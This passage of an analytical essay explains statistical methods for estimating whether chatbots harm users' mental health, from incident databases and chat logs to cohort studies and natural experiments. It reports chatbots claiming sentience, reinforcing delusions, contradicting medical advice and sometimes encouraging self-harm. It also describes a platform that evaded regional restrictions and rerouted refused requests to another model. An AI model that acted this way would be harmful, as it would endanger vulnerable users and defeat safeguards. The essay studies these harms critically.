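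Even if nobody knows the reporting rates, an analyst can calculate bounds. With no assumptions, the 5 reports among users could represent anywhere from 5 to 1,000 crises, a range too wide to be useful. But suppose experts agree that crises among users are between 2 and 10 times as likely to be reported as those among non-users. The observed risk ratio of 5 then implies a true ratio between 5/10 = 0.5 and 5/2 = 2.5, so the chatbot could be protective or harmful. If the experts could show that reporting rates differed at most threefold, the true ratio would be at least 1.7. As in Cornfield's reasoning, uneven reporting can fully account for an observed fivefold risk only if the reporting rates differ at least fivefold.

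### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete incident databases to estimate roughly how many incidents both databases missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose database A has 120 incidents, database B has 80, and 24 appear in both. Database A contains 24 of B's 80 incidents, or 30%. If B's incidents are typical, A also contains 30% of all incidents, so the total is 120/0.3 = 400. The general formula is:

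Estimated total = (size of A × size of B) ÷ overlap = (120 × 80) ÷ 24 = 400

Together the databases hold 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, and an estimated 224 more are missing from both, for a total of about 400. The 95% interval for that total is roughly 280 to 520, accounting only for chance.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. This is implausible for AI incidents, because both of the main databases depend largely on news. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but only 400 reached the press. If A independently picked up 30% of those 400 and B picked up 20%, they would hold 120 and 80 incidents and share 24, as in the example. The estimate of 400 would be correct for incidents in the news but would miss the other 600. It would be lower still if both databases favoured the most prominent stories, since that would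 increase the overlap.

Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If an analyst recognised only 16 of the 24 shared incidents because the two databases described the other eight differently, the estimate would rise to 600. Duplicates within a database also inflate the estimate.

Better estimates need sources that learn of harm by different routes, such as hospital records and news reports. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several overlapping reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. It notes which systems reported each incident and divides the incidents into groups, so that the chance of being reported can differ between groups. With three or more sources, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between sources. But they cannot tell from the overlaps whether some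 class of incidents has no chance of reaching any source.

### Looking for disproportionate reports

Drug-safety agencies have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report only some of the harmful reactions they see, and the agencies often do not know how many people took the drug. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix reported for other drugs.

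An agency could do the same for chatbots. Suppose it has 200 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which (20%) mention delusions, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of which (5%) mention delusions. The proportional reporting ratio is 20/5 = 4. Under one common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation.

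This method cancels out differences in popularity and in users' general willingness to complain. If people reported every problem with the first chatbot twice as often, 80 of its 400 reports would involve delusions, which is still 20%. The method fails when publicity changes how often people report only one kind of harm. If news stories doubled only the reports of delusions about this chatbot, there would be 80 among 240, and the ratio would rise to 6.7. If users instead filed 200 new complaints about privacy, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, although the chatbot would be no safer for people prone to delusions. An agency can therefore use a high ratio to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate risk.

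Such an analysis needs a large central collection of reports in standard categories. News databases are a poor substitute because the analysis would then mainly compare what journalists find interesting. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, AI-specific reporting duties existed only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The European reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to publish them, and the American laws cover only a few developers and the most extreme events.

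### Case reports and chat logs

A case series can describe in detail what happened to a group of people who all have the condition of interest, but it has no comparison group. Clinicians can also look for other causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode itself to substance use, which a news story about the chatbot might have left out. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that reports of this kind can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

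In the larger Danish study, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 patients whose notes suggested harm, most often worsened delusions. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively. The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, a figure that understates the rate of harm if staff rarely asked about chatbots and overstates it if some of the 38 would have deteriorated anyway. Notes about chatbots also became more common over time, and Aarhus University quotes the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, as saying that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase.

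Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than people's memories of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Many of the users came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and journalists referred some others. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

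These logs show that chatbots gave dangerous replies to real people in distress, but not how often, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Researchers cannot calculate a risk ratio from the logs. The same is true of the survey of 185 people in the first section. The logs do contain correlations. For example, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. These messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

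Using a language model to label the messages also introduces measurement error. Moore and colleagues checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm but only 82 of 133 for violence. When such messages are rare, even a fairly accurate labeller produces many false alarms.

### Who influenced whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 users to study whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. The best test would be an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour, but they considered this unethical. Instead, they tested whether the chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's later messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not prove that the chatbot's messages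 caused the user's.

In Mehta and colleagues' model, each delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages, and this effect fades with each turn. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. The chatbots' largest influence was on their own later messages. The model fitted the data much worse without the influence of chatbots on users (p < 0.001).

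This makes pure echoing less likely, but there are other explanations. The labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how firmly the user believes it. A chatbot may respond to signs of growing conviction that the labels don't capture, and its reply would then predict the user's next message without having caused it. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. Everyone in the sample had become deluded, so the analysis cannot show whether any of them would have stayed well without a chatbot. That question needs studies that recruit users before they fall ill.

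### What companies find when they look for misuse

Companies have much fuller records than journalists or support groups, but they decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. This total measures enforcement, so it would rise with better detection even if misuse fell. Accounts can also be banned for many reasons, including use from an unsupported country. Counts of AI-generated child abuse material also depend on how hard platforms search for it.

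Company logs are most useful for measuring exposure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of dating apps that passed off chatbots as real people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personalities talked to at least 25,000 people. A news database could not have produced such a figure. The logs do not show how much money these people lost in total or how they felt when they found out.

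The same document describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the scientists' names, and it does not claim they intended harm. In one case, a platform serving dozens of researchers had evaded the company's regional restrictions. In another, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application on a group of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

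This evidence is useful because it shows that trained scientists with access to laboratories want these models for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to get them. Unlike the novices in most uplift trials, these users already had practical skills. But the evidence is about attempts to do risky research, and nobody outside the projects knows whether any of them was an attempt to build a weapon. The count of 35 also doesn't show how common such efforts are, because Anthropic cannot see people who use other companies' models and may have missed some who use its own.

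The cases reveal much less about how much Claude helped, because Anthropic saw only the work done with it. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help with bird flu research was mainly clerical, because safeguards had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models. That is a reasonable expert judgement based on thousands of messages, but Anthropic had no similar researcher working without Claude to compare against. The company also has an interest in the outcome of such judgements.

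In the platform case, the developers built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, and they regained access to Claude within days of a ban. If another model would have given the same help, Claude made little difference, even where it did much of the work. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer. The cases support a risk model's assumption that capable people will seek AI's help with dangerous research, but they don't show how many of those people intend an attack or how much AI changes their chance of success.

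## Following users over time, with checks for hidden bias

Chat logs and case reports mostly describe people who already believe that a chatbot has harmed them. A cohort study starts earlier and also includes people who stay well. The main difficulty is that people choose how much to use a chatbot, and unhappy people may use it more.

### Distress as a cause of heavy use

Many people turn to AI because they already feel bad. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an online survey of 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025, found that 35% used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. The researchers classed 5.5% of respondents as heavy users, who regularly spent hours discussing their mental health concerns.

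Reverse causation, in which the outcome leads to the exposure, can make a harmless product look dangerous. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are depressed, and half of them become heavy chatbot users, compared with a fifth of the other 800. Then 100 of the 260 heavy users (38%) are depressed, compared with 100 of the 740 light users (14%). Heavy users are nearly three times as likely to be depressed, although the chatbot has affected nobody.

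*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among intensive users. It offers two explanations. Relying on chatbots may build a habit of turning to them instead of to people, or people with low well-being may seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensely. A one-off survey cannot rule out the second explanation.

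The survey by Perlis and colleagues has the same limitation. After adjustment for sociodemographic factors, people who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused the depression, the heaviest users should probably have scored highest, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether they did. Depression was associated with personal use but not with use for work or school.

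### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used random assignment to avoid some hidden bias. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Participants decided how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

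The table gives some of the regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting score. Positive coefficients mean more loneliness or more emotional dependence on the chatbot.

| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Researchers | +0.03 | −0.06 |
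| More time per day | Participants | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The last row describes a trend, so its size can't be compared with those in the other rows. The differences in loneliness between the assigned groups are tiny, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

People who talked to the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, but nobody had assigned them to talk longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for those who turned to the chatbot because they had a bad second week. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise how many minutes people spend talking to it.

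A subtler weakness is that Fang and colleagues adjusted the comparisons between assigned groups for daily time, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The adjustment in effect compares a text user and a voice user who both spent six minutes a day. That is ordinary with the engaging voice but long with text, so the text user may be unusually keen or lonely. The adjustment would also hide any harm caused by a voice keeping people talking longer. Comparing the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, would avoid both problems.

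Loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could have caused both changes. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence people developed in that week counts as part of their starting level.

Such a trial may include few of the people at greatest risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported on the same trial and also analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

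A more recent experiment tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness. According to Fortune (2026), people who talked to chatbots ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. This is better evidence that chatbots displace human company than a correlation with how many hours people chose to use them.

### Users followed for a year

Repeated surveys can show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. PsyPost reports a sample of 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys.

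When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Both directions may be real, because feelings of isolation change faster than a general sense of connection. But the evidence of harm depends on answers to a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

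In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They concluded that sustained use predicts lower well-being, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51).

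The significant result is a very small indirect association (−0.03, p = 0.025) between use of the service at the start and well-being a year later. It comes from multiplying two links: people who used the service heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users in the second survey had lower well-being. The second link relies on answers from a single survey, so unhappiness could have caused the heavy use. Zhang and colleagues think that less time with other people explains most of the association, but they measured that time only in the second survey.

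About 63% of the participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Each standard-deviation increase in use lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each standard-deviation increase in well-being lowered them by about 27%. Heavy users with high well-being were therefore especially underrepresented in the second survey, which could make heavy use look somewhat worse than it is.

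Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction is most convincing when some variable affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. They used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on the recruitment website. This number was a good predictor of who returned, but people who do many small paid tasks online may be short of work or company, in which case the number is also related to well-being.

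### Planning a cohort study as a trial

Target trial emulation reduces the errors in cohort studies that come from vague decisions about whom to compare and when to start follow-up. Researchers write down the trial they would have run if they could, then copy each part as closely as their observational data allow. Parikh and colleagues recommend the method for research on AI, and their study of adolescents and depression, outlined in the first section, can be set out this way. The version below adds two strategies and a starting day to their sketch.

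| Part of the trial | In the imagined trial | In the cohort study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Admit 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis of depression | Apply the same rule to existing records |
| Strategies | Tell one group to use a chatbot daily for 12 months and the other not to use one | Find teenagers whose behaviour matches either instruction |
| Assignment | Choose at random | Adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships |
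| Starting day | Start counting on the day of assignment | Start counting when a teenager is eligible and begins one of the strategies |
| Outcome | Count diagnoses, or scores of at least 11 on a depression questionnaire for adolescents | Count the same events |

Classifying teenagers by their chatbot use on the starting day avoids a bias that arises when harm changes how much they use it. Suppose researchers instead waited until the end of the year and classified them by average use. A girl who used a chatbot daily for three months, became depressed and gave it up would count as a light user, and the study would count her depression as a case among light users.

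Chatbot use and mood also affect each other during the year. Low mood in March may be a result of chatbot use in February and a cause of chatbot use in April. If researchers ignore it, it confounds the effect of April's use, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the effect of February's use. Researchers can instead weight people, as in the correction for uneven reporting of incidents. If 80% of teenagers with low mood continue daily use and 20% stop, each one who continues counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each one who stops counts as 1/0.2 = 5. In the weighted data, low mood no longer predicts who continues, and the estimate still includes the part of February's effect that occurs through mood.

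These steps cannot replace randomisation. If an unrecorded factor makes teenagers more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed, the emulated trial will be as biased as any other cohort study.

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) applied the method to American adults surveyed between June 2024 and January 2025. They compared people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower on a 0-to-27 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

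The upper limit of 0.59 is well below the 1.08-point gap between daily users and non-users in the team's one-off survey, although the two studies compared different levels of use. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes Perlis and colleagues suggesting that confounding may explain the earlier findings. That is plausible, but only 16.3% of the 19,099 participants returned for follow-up. The study also classified people by how often they used AI at the first survey, so it would miss any harm that had occurred by then. A trial would avoid this by following people from the day they started using AI.

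An average near zero is also compatible with serious harm to a minority. If frequent use raised the scores of one user in twenty by 10 points and affected no one else, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which is inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.81). But if frequent users returned at the same rate as others, only about 470 of them were left, too few to reliably reveal a small vulnerable group. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people.

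### The report of "severe negative outcomes"

A news story in October 2026 seemed to contradict the emulated trial. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that researchers had linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm. The headline contained a stronger claim, that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm.

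The story was about a paper by Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, which combines and interprets earlier research. They collected no new data on users. The quoted phrase comes from a sentence that cites three earlier publications, shortly after a passage on studies that found better mood and less loneliness. Maurich Novelli and colleagues also mention a national randomised trial in which a specially trained chatbot reduced depression and anxiety.

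The paper is a useful source of hypotheses. For example, it argues that chatbots may strengthen delusions by agreeing too readily with users. It also separates mechanisms with direct evidence from those that researchers have yet to test. But it does not compare new groups of users and non-users, so it adds no estimate of how often chatbots cause harm. Counting it as evidence alongside the studies it cites counts those studies twice.

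### Testing for bias with negative controls

Ordinary adjustment deals only with the confounders that researchers have measured. Negative controls can reveal some of the others. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a good control:

- **No causal effect:** the exposure must not cause a control outcome, and a control exposure must not cause the outcome.
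- **Shared bias:** whatever might distort the main result must distort the control result too.

The study of *13 Reasons Why* used homicide as a control outcome, but studies can also use a control exposure, as is common in research on pregnancy. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) lists studies that compared the mother's smoking with the father's. Both parents' habits reflect the family's circumstances, but the father's smoking should have much less effect on the child in the womb. If the child's outcome is as strongly associated with the father's smoking as with the mother's, the mother's smoking is probably not the cause.

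To detect bias, researchers repeat their analysis with the control in place of the real exposure or outcome. An association indicates that something is wrong. Finding no association is less informative, since the sample may be too small, two biases may cancel out, or the control may not share the important bias. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) adds that a small bias in the control result can accompany a large one in the main result. Researchers should therefore explain their choice of control in advance, but in a review of 184 papers cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias.

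Distress recorded before a person first used a chatbot is a promising control outcome. Suppose medical records show that people who became heavy users in 2026 were 1.3 times as likely as others to have been treated for depression in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbot use cannot have caused that difference, but a long-standing illness or chronic loneliness could have. This control is less good at revealing recent causes. If a divorce in 2025 led someone both to use a chatbot and to become depressed, the 2021 records would not show it.

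Researchers also cannot test for bias with the same information they used to choose participants. The study of adolescents excludes everyone with an earlier diagnosis of depression, so earlier diagnoses could not differ between users and non-users. Researchers would need another early sign of distress, such as visits to a school counsellor.

Hay fever would be a poor control outcome. Chatbots do not cause it, but neither do loneliness or money problems, so heavy users would probably have normal rates of hay fever even in a badly biased study.

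Using AI for programming might serve as a control exposure for using it as a companion, because the technology is similar but the user is not looking for company. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found a slightly larger association with depressive symptoms for programming (0.057) than for chat or companionship (0.039). Taken at face value, this suggests that bias alone could explain the result for companionship. In the American survey by Perlis and colleagues, however, only personal use was associated with depression, which is evidence against that explanation. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because lonely people have a reason to seek a companion but no special reason to write code. People who use AI at work also have jobs, and employed people tend to be healthier.

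Future use is a better control exposure. Starting to use a chatbot in 2027 cannot cause depression in 2026. If people who are depressed in 2026 are more likely to start using a chatbot in 2027, either distress leads to chatbot use or something else causes both. Researchers would have to limit this test to people who were not using chatbots in 2026, because heavy use tends to persist from year to year.

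### Correcting an estimate

Correcting for bias requires stronger assumptions than detecting it. Suppose heavy users are 1.6 times as likely as others to become depressed, and were already 1.3 times as likely to have been depressed before they first used a chatbot. The ratio of 1.3 must come from bias. If confounding inflates both ratios by the same factor, then:

Corrected risk ratio = 1.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.23

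Adjusting for the association with past depression lowers the apparent increase in risk from 60% to 23%, but this assumes that bias affects both outcomes equally. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call that assumption "restrictive and probably unrealistic". If recent events such as divorce or unemployment affect both chatbot use and current depression, confounding could inflate the main ratio by a factor of 1.6, which would mean the chatbot has no effect. If old illnesses matter less for current depression than for past depression, confounding might inflate the main ratio by a factor of only 1.1, and the true ratio would be 1.6/1.1 = 1.45. The assumption is even less likely to hold when the two outcomes are measured on different scales, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis and a questionnaire score.

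Chance adds more uncertainty, because both ratios are estimates. If the 95% intervals were 1.3 to 2.0 for the main ratio and 1.05 to 1.6 for the control, and their errors were independent, the interval for the corrected ratio would run from about 0.9 to 1.7. That interval includes 1, so the corrected result would not be statistically significant, even though both original results would be.

Measurement error can also make a correction inaccurate. Sanderson and colleagues simulated an exposure and a control exposure, neither of which had any effect. Confounding gave both an apparent effect of 0.14. When they misclassified 10% of people on the control exposure, its apparent effect fell to 0.093. Subtracting this from the exposure's 0.14 left a false effect of about 0.05. They conclude that researchers should not use control exposures to calculate a corrected effect, but can still use them as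 one piece of evidence among several.

More elaborate methods do not assume equal bias, but they make other assumptions. One combines a control exposure with a control outcome. Another uses dozens of controls to estimate how far results typically differ from zero when there is no real effect, then compares the main result with that spread. Bots and colleagues warn that this method reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. It also works poorly if the controls do not represent the biases in the main study.

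### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

When no good control exists, researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result, as Cornfield did for smoking. Cornfield's inequality sets a minimum for how much more common the confounder must be among exposed people. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, also accounts for how much the confounder raises the risk.

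Suppose a hidden factor is *x* times as common among users as among non-users and multiplies the risk of depression by *y*. The largest risk ratio it can produce on its own is *xy*/(*x* + *y* − 1). The E-value is the strength needed when *x* and *y* are equal. Setting *x*²/(2*x* − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving for *x* gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

- For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37.
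- For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72 ≈ 17.5.

To explain away a ratio of 1.5, a factor would have to be at least 2.37 times as common among users and multiply the risk by at least 2.37. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

Critics, including John Ioannidis, have objected that the E-value encourages false confidence. It depends only on the risk ratio, so it can't show whether a strong enough confounder exists. A researcher can report an E-value of 2.37, call it large, and never look for the confounder. In the reverse causation example at the start of this section, heavy users were 2.85 times as likely to be depressed. That gives a high E-value of 5.1, even though the chatbot had harmed nobody.

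VanderWeele and Ding replied that careless interpretation is to blame. No single E-value is large enough for every study, so researchers should compare it with the strength of known risk factors they have not adjusted for. They should also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval around an estimate of 1.5 began at 1.1, that E-value would be only 1.4.

The reply is reasonable, but the comparison is not encouraging for research on chatbots and depression. In unadjusted data from the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily users were 1.24 times as likely as the rest to have at least moderate depression, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. If a history of depression made current depression ten times as likely, that history would need to be only about 1.3 times as common among daily users as among the rest to explain the whole difference.

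## Bans, updates and withdrawals as natural experiments

Cohort studies can adjust for only some of the reasons people use chatbots heavily. A change imposed from outside partly avoids this problem. When a regulator blocks a service or a company withdraws a feature, users lose access whether or not they are lonely that week, so the change can stand in for random assignment. But bans are not randomly assigned to countries, and a country that blocks a chatbot may differ from its neighbours in many ways. Researchers therefore compare how much outcomes changed in each place, rather than the outcomes themselves.

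### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot service closes in one country and stays open in another. Hospitals in both countries record how many people per 100,000 they treat for self-harm in the year before the closure and the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where access ended | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Country where access continued | 48 | 47 | −1 |

The rate fell slightly even where nothing closed, so the closure probably does not explain the whole fall of 6. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

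(44 − 50) − (47 − 48) = −6 − (−1) = −5

Without the closure, the first country's rate would have been 49 instead of 44. Lasting differences between the countries, such as more thorough record-keeping in one, cancel out because they affect both years.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same amount if the service had stayed open. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the closure. Suppose the first country's rate had gone from 56 to 53 to 50 over the previous two years, while the second's went from 50 to 49 to 48. The first was already falling by 3 a year. On that trend it would have reached 47 anyway, so the closure would account for a fall of only 3.

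A placebo test with a false closure date, or a negative control outcome, can also give evidence against the assumption. Passing these tests does not prove the assumption, because a recession could still hit only one country in the month of the closure.

### When ChatGPT became unavailable

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and access returned on 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software. The effect then disappeared. A placebo test found no change in activities that ChatGPT could not help with.

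This is weak evidence even about programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined four measures of activity in two groups of developers, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a longer period and compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones both when the ban began and when it ended, since a real effect should reverse when access returns.

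The ban also reduced access to AI less than it seemed to. On its first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without the ban. They think developers produced less mainly because they spent time getting around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available.

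Service outages are closer to random than bans, but they are brief. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages. According to Singapore Management University, another study found that trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to analyse news rather than place orders.

These studies of the ban and the outages measured use and its effect on work, and none measured harm. Researchers could probably learn little about mental health from the same events. An outage might affect how many people call a crisis line that evening, but it is too short to show the effects of months of use. Italy's ban lasted four weeks and came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have depended on it for long.

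### When a companion changes

Studies of companion chatbots come closer to measuring harm, but they mostly measure the harm of losing a chatbot. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Posts containing phrases associated with poor mental health rose from 4 before the change (0.13% of posts) to 63 after it (0.65%).

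Some users were clearly distressed, and many blamed the change. But the number of posts per day had quadrupled, and contented users had little reason to post, so the fivefold rise in the share of mental health posts does not mean that illness among users rose fivefold. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar increase in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later update. They did not report these comparisons for mental health posts, and they acknowledge that the study is correlational.

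They then ran a randomised experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Users told to imagine that an update had made their companion cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. The score was 39 when users had the option to restore the old companion. This is evidence that such an update affects how people expect to feel. It does not show whether the update would make them ill.

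In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 shutdowns, restrictions and updates and analysed 19 of them, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider changes in mood. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

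These averages are probably too high for updates in general. An event qualified only if users lost the companion altogether or the change provoked a documented negative reaction. Software also classified the posts by their wording, so it may have mislabeled complaints that a company had killed someone's companion as suicidal posts. Uncertain dates could instead make the averages too low, because a gradual change blurs the difference between before and after.

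Another difficulty is that a replacement model can differ from the old one in several ways at once. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model to which some users had become attached, with GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, then retired it in February 2026. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracks the mood and topics of a forum for people with AI partners around the first withdrawal, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses users' complaints. Neither measures illness or injury. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the models' answers and found that the newer models recognised crises better but gave less safe advice. Even if users' health had changed sharply in August 2025, researchers could not have said which difference between the models was responsible.

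*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the other group (p = 0.03) and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. These volunteers had agreed to stop, knew when they could start again, and mostly used AI for work and other practical tasks. Someone whose AI partner disappears without warning is in a very different position, so this result does not contradict the distress on Replika's forums.

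### When users choose the date

Difference-in-differences can also compare people before and after they take up a product, but then it loses much of its advantage. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 1,984 Replika users on Reddit with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants, and people who had posted about neither. They compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after a starting date. Among Replika users, the share of posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more than in the comparison groups, and expressions of loneliness also rose more.

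Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends, and their method removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a lonely temperament. It cannot remove the effect of a recent event, such as a bereavement, that led someone to Replika. Grief-related language did rise among Replika users compared with users of other chatbots and voice assistants.

A more specific problem is that the starting date was the day a person first posted in a Replika forum, which could be long after they started using the app. The sample also included people who posted in February 2023, when the removal of erotic role-play brought many upset users to those forums. Part of the apparent effect of using Replika may therefore be distress at losing a feature.

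### How a real effect can disappear

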